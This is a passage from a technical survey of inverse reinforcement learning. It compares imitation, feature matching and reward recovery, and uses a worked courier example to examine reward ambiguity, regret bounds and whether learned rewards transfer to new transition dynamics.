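Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same case with the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a system that must drive in a city. They accept that imitation works well on the track. But the transition dynamics, discount factor and temperature may differ in the city, so their method optimizes the recovered reward there instead of imitating the drivers. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the slightly more cautious claim that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it came from, while a reward can "in principle" transfer.

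MacGlashan and Littman observe in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* that imitation gives a direct mapping from states to actions, which takes little computation to run, whereas a system that has learned the demonstrator's intention must still plan. The benefit, they write, is that such a system behaves well in novel states. This requires it to have learned the intention correctly, at least in the respects that matter in those states.

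Abbeel and Ng open their paper with Ng and Russell's motive in nearly the same words, but the theorem they then prove is only about policies. Their experiments support the claim that a reward is "succinct", since the apprentice on the large grid needed only a few demonstrations, which Abbeel and Ng attribute to its compact representation of the reward. But the apprentice always acted in the same environment as the demonstrator, so nothing in the paper tests whether a reward is "transferable".

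### Optimizing the learned weights is not matching

To reuse learned weights, an apprentice has to compute a policy that is optimal for them. That policy can be a bad one even in the environment where the apprentice watched the demonstrations. Suppose that, after watching the courier take the short route every morning, the apprentice infers ŵ = (0, 0, 0, −1), as if the courier cared only about not trampling flowers. No available route touches a flower, so the short route is optimal under these weights and they fit the demonstrations perfectly. But staying at the depot is also optimal under them, and its true value is 0, compared with 0.46 for the short route. A planner looking for an optimal policy could return either one. An apprentice that matched features would never settle on staying, because the features of staying are 1.43 away from the courier's.

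Requiring the weight vector to have length 1 rules out w = 0 but not this ŵ, which has length 1 and still gives every available route the same value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute such trivial solutions to the fact that a policy can be optimal under many rewards and the fact that a reward can have many optimal policies. They also distinguish two shortfalls. The first is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy under the *learned* reward, which the learning algorithm can drive toward zero. The second is how far the learned reward's best policy falls short under the *true* reward, which is what the user cares about. For the flower weights, the first is 0 and the second can be as large as 0.46.

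One remedy is to choose weights that leave no tie. Ng and Russell suggest picking a reward that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from worse ones. For the courier, a simple version takes the weights of length at most 1 that give the short route the largest lead over its closest rival. These are about (0.28, 0.28, −0.92, 0). The short route now wins by 0.37, and an apprentice that optimizes these weights does exactly what the courier does. But the weights are still badly off, because they make an hour's walk cancel the value of 1.7 deliveries, when the true figure is 0.4. The apprentice would therefore refuse any delivery that took more than 36 minutes, while the courier would walk for up to two and a half hours.

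Separation also fails if the demonstrator randomizes. The courier who tosses a coin between the short and long routes is optimal only if the two routes have equal value, so the learned weight on walking has to be zero. An apprentice that optimizes such weights may take the long route every morning and earn 0.38, while the coin-tosser earns 0.42.

A bonus for randomness removes the ties. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove this for the case where the learned cost, or negative reward, can take any value for each state and action. Matching then means taking each action in each state as often as the demonstrator does, and the learned costs are again the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match. Because the bonus is strictly concave in these frequencies, only one set of frequencies is optimal for any given costs. For the learned costs, that set is the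 demonstrator's, so optimizing them with the bonus reproduces the demonstrator's behavior.

In the courier example, a soft-optimal apprentice with the flower weights would choose each of the three routes a third of the time and earn 0.28. The soft-optimal courier takes the short route on 69% of mornings, so the method would reject those weights because the behavior doesn't match. This result depends on the apprentice planning with the same bonus and dynamics.

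### What an error in the weights can cost

How much can an apprentice lose by optimizing the wrong weights? Let π̂ be an optimal policy for ŵ and π* an optimal policy for w*, both in the same environment. The regret is the true value of π* minus the true value of π̂. Adding and subtracting the same quantity under ŵ gives

regret = w*·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)) = (w* − ŵ)·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)) + ŵ·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)).

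The last term is zero or negative, because no policy does better than π̂ under ŵ. Dropping it leaves

regret ≤ (w* − ŵ)·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)).

This needs only linear rewards and the definition of an optimal policy. If the planner returns a π̂ that falls short of the optimum under ŵ by up to α, the bound grows by α.

The first factor is the error in the weights. The second is the difference in feature expectations between the policy the apprentice should have followed and the one it did follow. The bound is their dot product, so an error matters only along directions in which the two policies' feature expectations differ. Four sets of wrong weights for the courier show that the size of the error matters little by itself.

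| Learned weights (parcel, gate, hours, flowers) | Length of w* − ŵ | Route chosen | Bound | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5, −0.2, 0) | 0.77 | Short | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, −0.05, −0.3) | 0.15 | Short | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.01, −0.3) | 0.21 | Long | 0.084 | 0.08 |
| (0, 0, 0, −1) | 0.88 | Stay (tied) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The weights that reward gates are far from the true ones, but their error is flat, so it would be harmless whichever route the apprentice took. The weights that understate the dislike of walking have an error that is only slack. It causes no loss here because the apprentice still picks the short route, which makes the second factor zero. Once the weight on walking turns slightly positive, the apprentice switches to the long route and the loss jumps to 0.08. The bound is slightly higher than the loss because it leaves out the 0.004 by which the learned weights prefer the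 long route. When the learned weights rate the two routes equally, the bound is exact.

The derivation doesn't use the demonstrations, so it holds in any environment that both policies belong to. This is why the second view is persuasive. When the apprentice moves to a new environment, the weights stay the same but the available policies change. If a path through the flowerbed opens, two policies can differ in how many flowers they trample, and the missing penalty of 0.3 can lead the apprentice to choose the worse one. The inequality also sets a higher standard than Abbeel and Ng's bound, because regret compares the apprentice with the best available policy rather than with the demonstrator.

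For soft-optimal policies, a small error causes less regret than the linear bound suggests. Villin and colleagues show that the regret is then a weighted square of the error, where the weighting measures how strongly the optimal policy responds to a change in the weights. For example, if the apprentice of the soft-optimal courier at a temperature of 0.1 sets the weight on walking to −0.1 instead of −0.2, it loses about 0.0019, counting the randomness bonus as part of the value. Setting the weight to −0.15 halves the error and cuts the loss to about 0.0005, roughly a quarter. The regret is quadratic because a soft-optimal policy shifts gradually as the weights change, whereas an ordinary optimal policy stays the same until it changes abruptly. If changing the weights in some direction doesn't affect the policy at all, an error of any size in that direction causes no loss.

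### The reply: an imitator never optimizes ŵ

Defenders of feature matching can grant all of this and answer that their apprentice never has to rely on ŵ. In Abbeel and Ng's method the weights only guide the search, so if a tie leads the planner to a poor policy in one round, later rounds can correct it. Ho and Ermon note that researchers often judge reward-learning algorithms by how well the optimal actions for the learned cost perform. They ask why an algorithm should learn a cost at all, when doing so takes a lot of computation and doesn't tell the apprentice how to act. They see inverse reinforcement learning as a roundabout way of matching the demonstrator's frequencies, and they propose learning the policy directly.

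Piot and colleagues tried to settle whether the detour is worth it. They first compared theoretical bounds. For an apprentice that copies actions with a classifier, they prove that the loss in true value is at most

2C·R·ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is how often the classifier picks an action the demonstrator would not, R is the largest reward, and C equals 1 if the training states occur as often as they do for the demonstrator. The corresponding bound for SCIRL, a reward-learning algorithm, has extra error terms, and they conclude that in theory estimating a reward "only adds errors".

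That conclusion is too strong. The SCIRL bound limits how far the demonstrator falls short under the learned reward. That shortfall was zero for the flower weights even though the apprentice could lose everything, so the bound isn't comparable with a bound on true value. The copying bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% error rate, it is 200 times the largest reward, and no two policies can differ in value by more than that.

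Piot and colleagues' experiments support the opposite conclusion in some cases. They generated 100 random decision processes with 50 to 100 states each and trained the algorithms on single demonstrations of 50 to 500 steps. When every state-action pair had its own random reward, copying overtook the two reward-learning algorithms as the data grew. When at most one pair in fifty carried a reward, the reward learners did better with little data, and better still when the reward depended only on the state. They suggest that a wrong action matters little when rewards are everywhere, because similar rewards follow, but that the apprentice has to stay on the right path when rewards are sparse.

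This is evidence against copying actions more than against matching features. The reward learners planned with the exact dynamics, which the copying apprentice never used, so part of their advantage may come from planning, which Abbeel and Ng's apprentice also does. The comparison did not test whether a reward learner beats a feature matcher in the demonstrator's own environment, and there is no theoretical reason to expect it to with good features and enough data.

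So the reply succeeds for an apprentice that works where the demonstrator worked and wants only to do as well. But it gives up Ng and Russell's reason for wanting a reward, because the procedure doesn't guarantee that the weights themselves are accurate. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* accordingly measures the quality of imitation and the error in the recovered reward separately. An apprentice that uses ŵ to plan in a different garden needs a further argument that the errors in ŵ are harmless there, since even a perfect match in the demonstrator's garden doesn't show this.

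## The third view: ambiguity is harmless or harmful only for a given use

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) argue that ambiguity about a reward does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. This rule covers both imitation in the old garden and planning in a new one.

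### Two ways of sorting rewards

Let f stand for the source of data. It takes a reward R and returns what an observer with unlimited data would see if R were the true reward. An observer cannot tell two rewards apart if f gives the same output for both, so f sorts all possible rewards into classes. Let g stand for the use. It takes a reward and returns whatever someone wants from it, such as the best policy, and so it also sorts rewards into classes. The ambiguity in f is harmless for g if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

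f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g, meaning that the data separate rewards at least as finely as the use requires. Mail sorted by street is good enough for someone who needs it sorted by town, but not the other way round.

Suppose the data are the courier's best route. Then w* and ŵ fall in the same class, because the short route is best under both. Finding the best of the three routes passes the test trivially, because the data already give the answer. Deciding whether the long route is better than staying at the depot does not. The weights (0.15, 0, −0.5, 0) also make the short route best, but they value the long route at −0.15, while w* values it at 0.38. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, except in an environment with one state and two actions, optimal behavior does not always determine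 how the other policies rank. Skalse and colleagues point out that the full ranking can matter in practice, because a learning algorithm may settle for a policy that isn't the best. A soft-optimal courier's route frequencies would reveal the ranking.

Even finding the best policy from demonstrations depends on how the demonstrator breaks ties. Skalse and colleagues assume that an optimal demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action. Under the weights that only penalize flowers, all three routes are optimal, so a courier with those weights would sometimes stay at the depot. An observer who sees the short route every morning can then rule out those weights. If the courier might break ties by habit, the weights remain possible. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* proves that without the assumption about ties, optimal behavior is in general too ambiguous to compute an optimal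 policy from, even in the same environment.

Imitation needs no such assumption. Skalse and colleagues show that any result computable from the data alone passes the test, because equal data give equal results. This includes a copy of the demonstrator's policy. Planning under changed dynamics requires more than the data, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* proves that it fails the test for all the standard models of the demonstrator when the reward may depend on the next state.

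The same ordering also ranks sources of data, and surprisingly, comparisons that contain mistakes can be more informative than comparisons that don't. A judge who never errs reveals only which of two paths is better. If the judge errs more often when the values are close, the error rate also reveals the size of the gap. The size of the gap matters when outcomes are uncertain. For example, w* and the weights (0.2, 0, −0.3, 0) rank the courier's three routes in the same order. Offered either the long route for certain or a coin toss between the short route and staying, someone with w* should take the long route (0.38 against 0.23), while someone with the other weights should take the coin toss (0.07 against 0.02). Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, most of the sources they study are enough to compute an optimal policy, with error-free comparisons the notable exception.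 The advantage of noisy comparisons relies on unlimited data and on errors that follow the assumed formula exactly.

### From yes or no to how much

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this test is hard to apply and gives only a yes-or-no answer. One reward that leads to a different result is enough to fail it, however small the difference.

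Their example is a single choice among three actions, with two rewards that fit the data. The first reward gives the actions values of 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. The two rewards have different best actions, so the test fails even if Δ is 0.1, although an apprentice that always takes the first action would then lose at most 0.1. The mix with the smallest worst-case loss takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ) and the second otherwise. When Δ is 0.1, it takes the first action about 91% of the time and loses about 0.09 under either reward. Lazzati and Metelli's suggestion to mix the first two actions equally is a slip, since that mix loses 0.5 if the first reward is true.

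Their graded version of the test has three ingredients. The *feasible set* F contains every reward that fits all the feedback, and each new piece of feedback can only shrink it. A use comes with a set of options x, which may be policies, numbers or even rewards. Finally, a loss L(r, x) gives the cost of choosing x if r is the true reward. The apprentice doesn't know r, so Lazzati and Metelli recommend the option whose worst loss over the feasible set is smallest. They call that loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the use:

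uninformativeness = min over x of max over r in F of L(r, x).

For imitation, L(r, x) is the absolute difference between the demonstrator's value and the value of policy x, both under r. If x is the demonstrator's own policy, the difference is zero for every r. Losses can't be negative, so the uninformativeness is zero. This holds for any feasible set, so imitation requires no information about the reward. If rewards are linear, matching the demonstrator's feature expectations also makes the loss zero. This is Abbeel and Ng's guarantee in different notation, and Lazzati and Metelli count Abbeel and Ng's algorithm among those that already make the worst-case choice.

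For planning, L(r, x) is the regret of x if r is the true reward. In the demonstration environment, an apprentice can again copy an optimal demonstrator at no loss, because the demonstrator is optimal under every reward in the feasible set. If the demonstrator may fall short of the optimum by up to t, copying loses at most t.

Now suppose the garden changes so the courier can deliver at a side door without passing the gate, or pass the gate without delivering. For simplicity, let w* and ŵ be the only candidate reward weights.

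| Choice | Loss if w* is true | Loss if ŵ is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate only | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Side door | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 54% gate only, 46% side door | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the apprentice takes "gate only" with probability p, it loses 0.46p on average under w* and 0.54(1 − p) under ŵ. Raising p increases the first loss and lowers the second, so the worst-case loss is smallest where they are equal, at p = 0.54. The uninformativeness is therefore about 0.25, averaged over many mornings. On any one morning the apprentice either chooses correctly or loses the full 0.46 or 0.54.

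The same two candidates give different results for other uses.

| Use | Worst-case choice | Uninformativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the courier in the old garden | Short route | 0 |
| Find the best route in the old garden | Short route | 0 |
| Choose between the two new options | 54% gate only, 46% side door | 0.25 |
| Estimate how much better the side door is than "gate only" | −0.04 | 0.50 |
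| Report the weights themselves | (0.25, 0.25, −0.2, −0.15) | 0.38 |

In the fourth row, the true answer is 0.46 under w* and −0.54 under ŵ, so the safest estimate is the midpoint. The loss in the last row is a distance between weight vectors, so it isn't comparable with the others. The safest weights in that row are also a midpoint and match neither candidate. Lazzati and Metelli note that the safest reward to report can lie outside the feasible set, although most work on reward learning looks for a reward inside it.

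These figures also depend on which weight vectors the apprentice considers. If it allows every vector that makes the short route optimal and whose absolute weights sum to at most 1, then either a delivery or the gate could be worth 1 and everything else 0. The best mix of the two new options is then an even split, with a worst-case loss of 0.5.

Lazzati and Metelli tried the method on a simulated three-lane road, where a person called Alice assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object. The learner received six pieces of feedback and had to estimate how much Alice preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. The feasible rewards gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by about 1.64. But a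 midpoint always halves the largest possible error, so this improvement follows from geometry more than from the experiment. The width of the range is more useful, because it shows that the learner can't yet be sure which policy Alice prefers.

### Worst case or average

An apprentice could instead minimize its average loss over the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prefer this approach in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They consider it a compromise between the worst-case choice, which can be too conservative, and the common practice of picking any feasible reward and hoping it is right.

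Minimizing average loss is much easier than minimizing worst-case loss. The value of a policy is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward, or *centroid*, and finding it takes only one planning problem. The worst-case choice is generally hard to compute because the apprentice has to search for the reward under which each policy does worst compared with the best alternative.

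If the courier's apprentice gives w* and ŵ equal probability, their centroid is (0.25, 0.25, −0.2, −0.15). A parcel and a gate are then worth the same, and "gate only" wins by 0.04 because it takes slightly less walking. The apprentice chooses it every morning. Its average loss across the two candidates is 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the worst-case mix, but its worst-case loss is 0.46 instead of 0.25. Because w* is true, the apprentice loses 0.46. If it had given w* a probability above 54%, it would have chosen the side door and lost nothing.

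Averaging depends on a prior, a set of weights for how plausible each candidate is. A uniform prior can favor some policies over others. One of Lazzati and Metelli's examples has two states with two actions each, and so four deterministic policies. If every reward between −1 and 1 is equally likely and the discount factor is close to 1, one of these policies is optimal with a probability of only 1/6 instead of 1/4. They therefore bound the rewards through the values those rewards induce, so that every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal in the demonstration environment. They also show that the policies may not be equally likely to be optimal in a new environment, which is where the apprentice needs the prior.

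Choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss doesn't require a prior over rewards, but it still requires a limit on their size. Without that limit, multiplying a feasible reward by a thousand keeps it feasible and makes every loss a thousand times larger. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which every policy has an infinite worst-case loss, so the criterion can't distinguish between them. A limit solves this, but different limits may favor different policies.

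With their prior, the centroid has a simple formula. For an optimal, deterministic demonstrator, it gives a reward of 1 to the demonstrated action in each state the demonstrator visited and 0 to the other actions there. In states the demonstrator never visited, every action gets 1/A, where A is the number of actions. For a soft-optimal demonstrator who visits every state, each action's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. An apprentice that plans with the centroid in the demonstration environment finds a policy that is optimal under the true reward, if the apprentice has the right model of how the demonstrator chooses.

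The formula for a deterministic demonstrator also needs little data, because the apprentice only has to see each visited state once. If there are 20 such states and each run has at least a 10% chance of reaching any given one, about 60 sufficiently long runs are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% confidence.

But this reward contains nothing about parcels, gates or anything else the demonstrator might care about. Each state and action has its own separate reward, so we can infer little about one from evidence about another, and averaging over everything unknown mainly produces a reward for repeating what the demonstrator did. The simulations fit this reading. Lazzati and Metelli took demonstrations on a 10-by-10 grid and then reversed the directions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The centroid's policy behaved much like the policy whose state and action frequencies came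 closest to the demonstrator's. Copying actions directly could produce meaningless behavior, and planning with an arbitrary feasible reward gave a policy "rather uncorrelated" with the demonstrator's.

These simulations compare patterns of behavior, not losses under a true reward, so they don't show that averaging serves the demonstrator's aims better. The centroid rewards the action labeled "right" even where that action now moves the agent left, which doesn't help if the demonstrator only wanted to reach a certain square. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers considered the logarithmic reward and found that it could lead to errors in new environments.

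### Knowing the use and trusting the candidates

Both versions of the test require someone to specify the use first. Lazzati and Metelli think that having a specified use is "almost always the case" in practice. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that will work in one known building, but less so for a reward that its designers plan to publish for others to use. For planning, the use includes the new transition dynamics, so "deliver parcels in other gardens" isn't specific enough to calculate a loss.

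The apprentice can postpone part of this problem by keeping the whole feasible set instead of a single ŵ. When the garden changes, it can calculate the new losses and choose again. But it can't postpone collecting evidence. If nobody considered a side door while the courier was available to answer questions, the apprentice may discover only after the courier has left that its data are uninformative.

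Worst-case choices can also be far too cautious. The best mix in the changed garden leaves 54% of parcels undelivered because it protects against the possibility that the courier values walking through gates. Most people would dismiss that possibility, but the calculation gives it as much influence as the truth. A designer can fix this by using such knowledge to narrow the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli's framework accepts almost any statement about the reward as feedback, so the designer could add that a delivery is worth at least as much as passing a gate. This rules out ŵ, and the apprentice can then choose the side door with no loss. The uninformativeness, 0.25, is a rough indication of how much that statement could be worth each morning.

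Excluding candidate rewards is also risky, because the worst-case guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the feasible set, and a wrong model of the demonstrator can exclude it. How much this matters again depends on the use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* considers a learner that assumes the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value. If the learner only needs an optimal policy for the same environment, it will find one from any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If it needs the full ranking of policies, its model of the demonstrator can be wrong only about the temperature, which sets how steeply the probability rises with value.

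## Whether learned weights carry over to new transition dynamics

When the transition dynamics change, the demonstrator's old behavior may no longer be possible, let alone best. The apprentice then has to rely on the reward weights or feature totals it learned earlier, and either can lead to poor behavior.

### The courier in a rearranged garden

Suppose a wall now separates the garden gate from the front door. The courier can walk through the gate and come home, deliver at the side door from the previous section, or stay at the depot.

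| Choice | Parcel delivered | Gate passed | Hours walked | Flowers trampled | Value under w* | Value under ŵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate only | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.48 |
| Side door | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.06 |

An apprentice that optimizes ŵ chooses "gate only" and earns −0.02, so its regret is 0.46. In the old garden, every route's value under the same weights equaled its true value.

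The direction (1, −1, 0, 0), which moves reward from the gate to the parcel, causes the trouble. It was flat in the old garden because any two routes there differed by as many parcels as gates. Here the side door and "gate only" differ by (1, −1, 0.2, 0), and the dot product of this difference with the direction is 2. Moving half a point of reward from the parcel to the gate therefore changes the comparison by one point, from a lead of 0.46 for the side door to a lead of 0.54 for "gate only".

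Feature matching doesn't solve the problem. The courier's old feature expectations were (1, 1, 0.2, 0). No policy in the new garden can match them, because no choice both delivers the parcel and passes the gate. The apprentice gets closest by taking "gate only" half the time and the side door half the time. This mix earns 0.21, while always taking the side door would earn 0.44. Its feature expectations are still 0.71 away from the courier's, so Abbeel and Ng's bound allows a shortfall larger than the courier's old total reward.

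Still, the matching apprentice does much better than the one that optimized ŵ. The mix would also earn 0.21 if ŵ were the true weights, since it gives up half of each thing the courier might have wanted. It is therefore a reasonable hedge if the apprentice can't tell whether the courier wanted parcels or gates, but a poor choice if it can.

Some changes in the dynamics are harmless. The flood and the footbridge in the earlier example changed only walking times, and ŵ led to the right choice both times. A designer who knows the new dynamics can check for danger without knowing any weights, by testing whether the feature differences between the new options are linear combinations of those between the old ones. In the old garden, the differences were (1, 1, 0.2, 0) between the short route and staying, and (0, 0, 0.4, 0) between the long route and the short one. No combination of these contains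 a parcel without a gate, so the rearranged garden fails the check.

Passing the check rules out harm from flat directions but not from slack ones. Suppose the apprentice believes that an hour's walk lowers the reward by 0.05, when it actually lowers it by 0.2. This error was harmless on the original routes. But if the next customer lives three hours away, behind a gate of the old kind, the apprentice expects to gain 0.35 from the delivery and instead loses 0.1.

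### Small changes and large hidden rewards

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an impossibility result for planning under new dynamics, covering rewards that may depend on the next state. The result applies even if the dynamics change in only one state. Whatever the demonstrator does, some of the rewards that fit the behavior are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance between rewards allows.

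Suppose, for example, that a left turn at the depot leads to a dry path or a muddy one with equal probability. A learned reward could wrongly add 100 for the dry path and subtract 100 for the muddy one. In the old environment these errors average to zero, so they change no policy's value. If the city then improves its drains slightly, so that the left turn leads to the dry path 51% of the time, each left turn gains a spurious reward of 2, which is four times the value of a delivery. The demonstrations don't limit the size of these errors, so even a tiny change in the probabilities can outweigh the true reward if the errors are large enough.

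Potential shaping causes the same problem when the reward depends only on the state and action. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, shaping adds

γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

to the reward, where the expectation is over next states s′ under the old dynamics P. These additions no longer cancel under new dynamics P′, which leave a remainder at every step:

γ (E_P[Φ(s′)] − E_P′[Φ(s′)]).

This is the change in the expected potential of the next state, and a planner will treat it as real reward.

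The same paper proves a similar result for the discount factor. Shaping that cancels under a discount factor γ₁ leaves an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) at each step under γ₂. If a state has a potential of 100, changing the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.89 creates a spurious reward of 1 each time the agent enters it. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect the next state, because the agent never has to choose between a reward now and a larger one later.

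These results assume that the reward can take any value in every state, and a short list of features rules out most such rewards. With the courier's four features, a learner can't assign reward to dry paths. But it can still shift reward from the parcel to the gate, which was enough to make the apprentice choose badly in the rearranged garden.

### Watching in a second environment

If the demonstrator also works in the new environment, the learner can compare behavior in both. Suppose the soft-optimal courier, whose route frequencies reveal differences in value between routes, works in the two gardens. From the old garden, the learner can infer that the parcel and gate weights add up to 0.5 and that an hour's walk is worth −0.2. In the rearranged garden, "gate only" is worth 0.02 less than staying. The walk accounts for all of that difference, so the gate's weight is 0 and the parcel's is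 0.5. The flower weight remains unknown because neither garden has a path through flowers.

For rewards with a separate value for each state and action, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a general form of this argument, which they credit to Rolland and colleagues (2022). A soft-optimal demonstrator in a single environment leaves |S| independent directions of shaping undetermined, where |S| is the number of states. An error in the reward survives a second environment only if it is shaping in both. One such error always exists, namely adding the same constant everywhere, and it is harmless in an endless, discounted task. The demonstrations therefore settle everything that matters if the constant is the *only* direction the two environments share. This is the rank condition,

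rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

Here P⁰ and P¹ are the two transition matrices, and the matrix E copies each state's potential to all the actions available there. Each block has |S| independent columns, one for each direction of shaping. If the blocks have only the constant in common, there are 2|S| − 1 independent directions in total.

The condition assumes the learner knows exactly how often the demonstrators take each action. Real learners have to estimate these frequencies, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an example with two states and two actions to show how badly learning from estimates can fail. The demonstrators earn 1 for every step spent in state 1 and nothing in state 0, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1.

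- In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does.
- In the second, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β.

Suppose the learner gets the sign of the reward wrong and concludes that the demonstrators want to *avoid* state 1. This fits the demonstrations from the first environment perfectly, because actions have no effect there and the demonstrators choose at random under either reward. In the second environment, a demonstrator has only a slight reason to avoid the special action. With β = 0.01, the demonstrator takes it in about 49.8% of visits to state 0, while someone with the reversed reward would take it in about 50.2%. The learner would need about 100,000 choices to tell these apart reliably, even though the rank condition holds for every β above zero.

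The mistake becomes expensive in a third environment, where state 1 is permanent and an agent in state 0 can either stay or move to state 1. Under the true reward it should move at once. Under the reversed reward it should stay where it is. Without any bonus for randomness, and with each starting state equally likely, the right policy earns 9.5 and the reversed one earns 5.0. With the bonus, the loss is about 4.81, the figure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. (The formula they print for the third environment gives a loss of only about 1.14 and is probably a misprint, since the environment described here reproduces their figure.)

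### From a yes-or-no condition to an angle

The two environments in this example differ just enough to satisfy the rank condition. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much they differ with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces of higher dimension. If we ignore constants, the rewards that fit the first environment form a line through the true reward, and those that fit the second form another. When β is small, the two lines are almost parallel. The learned reward has to lie close to both, but it can still be far from the point where they cross.

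In general, the first principal angle between two environments' shaping spaces is always zero, because both contain the constants. The rank condition holds exactly when the second angle, θ₂, is above zero. Suppose that each demonstrator falls short of the best policy under the learned reward by at most ε̂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the reward then loses at most

ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

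in *any* environment with the same states and actions. The constants η and σ measure how closely policies and rewards are tied together by the randomness bonus.

Halving a small angle makes this bound four times as large. The learning algorithm needs a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε̂², so keeping the same guarantee at half the angle takes about 16 times as many. In the rearranged garden, by contrast, a single morning is almost enough to distinguish w* from ŵ. At a temperature of 0.1, a courier with weights w* uses the side door on about 98% of mornings, while one with weights ŵ uses it on fewer than 1%.

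Two environments can look very different without having a large angle between them, because the angle depends on whether the consequences of actions differ. For example, suppose the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. Changing 0.75 to 0.25 alters the dynamics a great deal but leaves exactly the same rewards undetermined, so demonstrations from both versions are no more informative than demonstrations from one.

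The guarantee is also very loose. With the usual entropy bonus, its constant includes the factors exp(2R/((1 − γ)T)) and |A|^(2 + 1/(1 − γ)), where R is the largest reward, T is the temperature and |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and T = R, the product of these factors is about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and leave open whether they can be improved. The formula is more useful for judging which pairs of environments are informative than for calculating how many demonstrations to collect.

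### Transfer to similar dynamics

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also have a theorem for a learner that sees only one environment. Here the relevant angle is the largest one, θmax, between the demonstration environment and the new one. The loss in the new environment is at most

(2/η) · max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θmax),

where D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible. More demonstrations reduce ε̂, but they do nothing to the second term.

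This is consistent with the impossibility result, which shows that even tiny changes can be disastrous, because that result places no limit on how large a hidden error can be relative to the true reward. Here, D limits it. If the designer can rule out a spurious reward of 100 for dry paths, a small change in the drains can do only a little damage.

The sine of θmax is at most γ/(1 − γ) · √(|S|/|A|) times the spectral norm of the change in the transition matrix. With 36 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 27. If the norm of the change is above about 0.04, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the angle, but the designer can still calculate the angle directly.

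Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their theory on a 6-by-6 grid with wind. With probability β, the wind pushed the agent one extra step. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind, so a larger β made the environments more different. The learner received between 1,000 and 1,000,000 100-step demonstrations from each demonstrator, and the researchers repeated the experiment with ten randomly generated rewards. They then used the learned reward to plan in two other environments, a grid with a strong south wind and a windless grid where each movement command moved the agent in a different direction than before.

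Transfer improved as the angle between the demonstrators' environments grew, especially in the grid with altered commands. But the learner needed a great many demonstrations, as expected for a reward with 144 separate values, one for each cell and action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest restricting rewards to a smaller class and cite Abbeel and Ng's features as an example. Features reduce the data needed here for the same reason as in imitation, and they also remove many of the shaping directions that make transfer fail.

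### Can a single environment be enough?

A second environment is often unavailable, so some researchers try to restrict the reward instead. A popular restriction is to let it depend only on the state. Suppose that the learned reward differs from the true one by shaping with potentials f(s). Since neither reward depends on the action, the difference

γ E[f(s′) | s, a] − f(s)

must be the same for every action a. All the actions available in a state must therefore lead to the same expected potential. In a maze where one step leads to cell x and another leads to cell y, this means that f(x) = f(y). If enough such pairs link all the cells, f must be constant, and the learned reward is right up to a constant.

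Some environments lack these links. Suppose every move takes a piece on a chessboard to a square of the other color. If a learner adds 1 to the reward on every white square and subtracts γ on every black one, the changes cancel after each pair of moves, so a soft-optimal demonstrator's behavior stays the same. But if the piece can stand still in the next environment, a planner with this reward may keep it on a white square to collect the extra 1 at every step.

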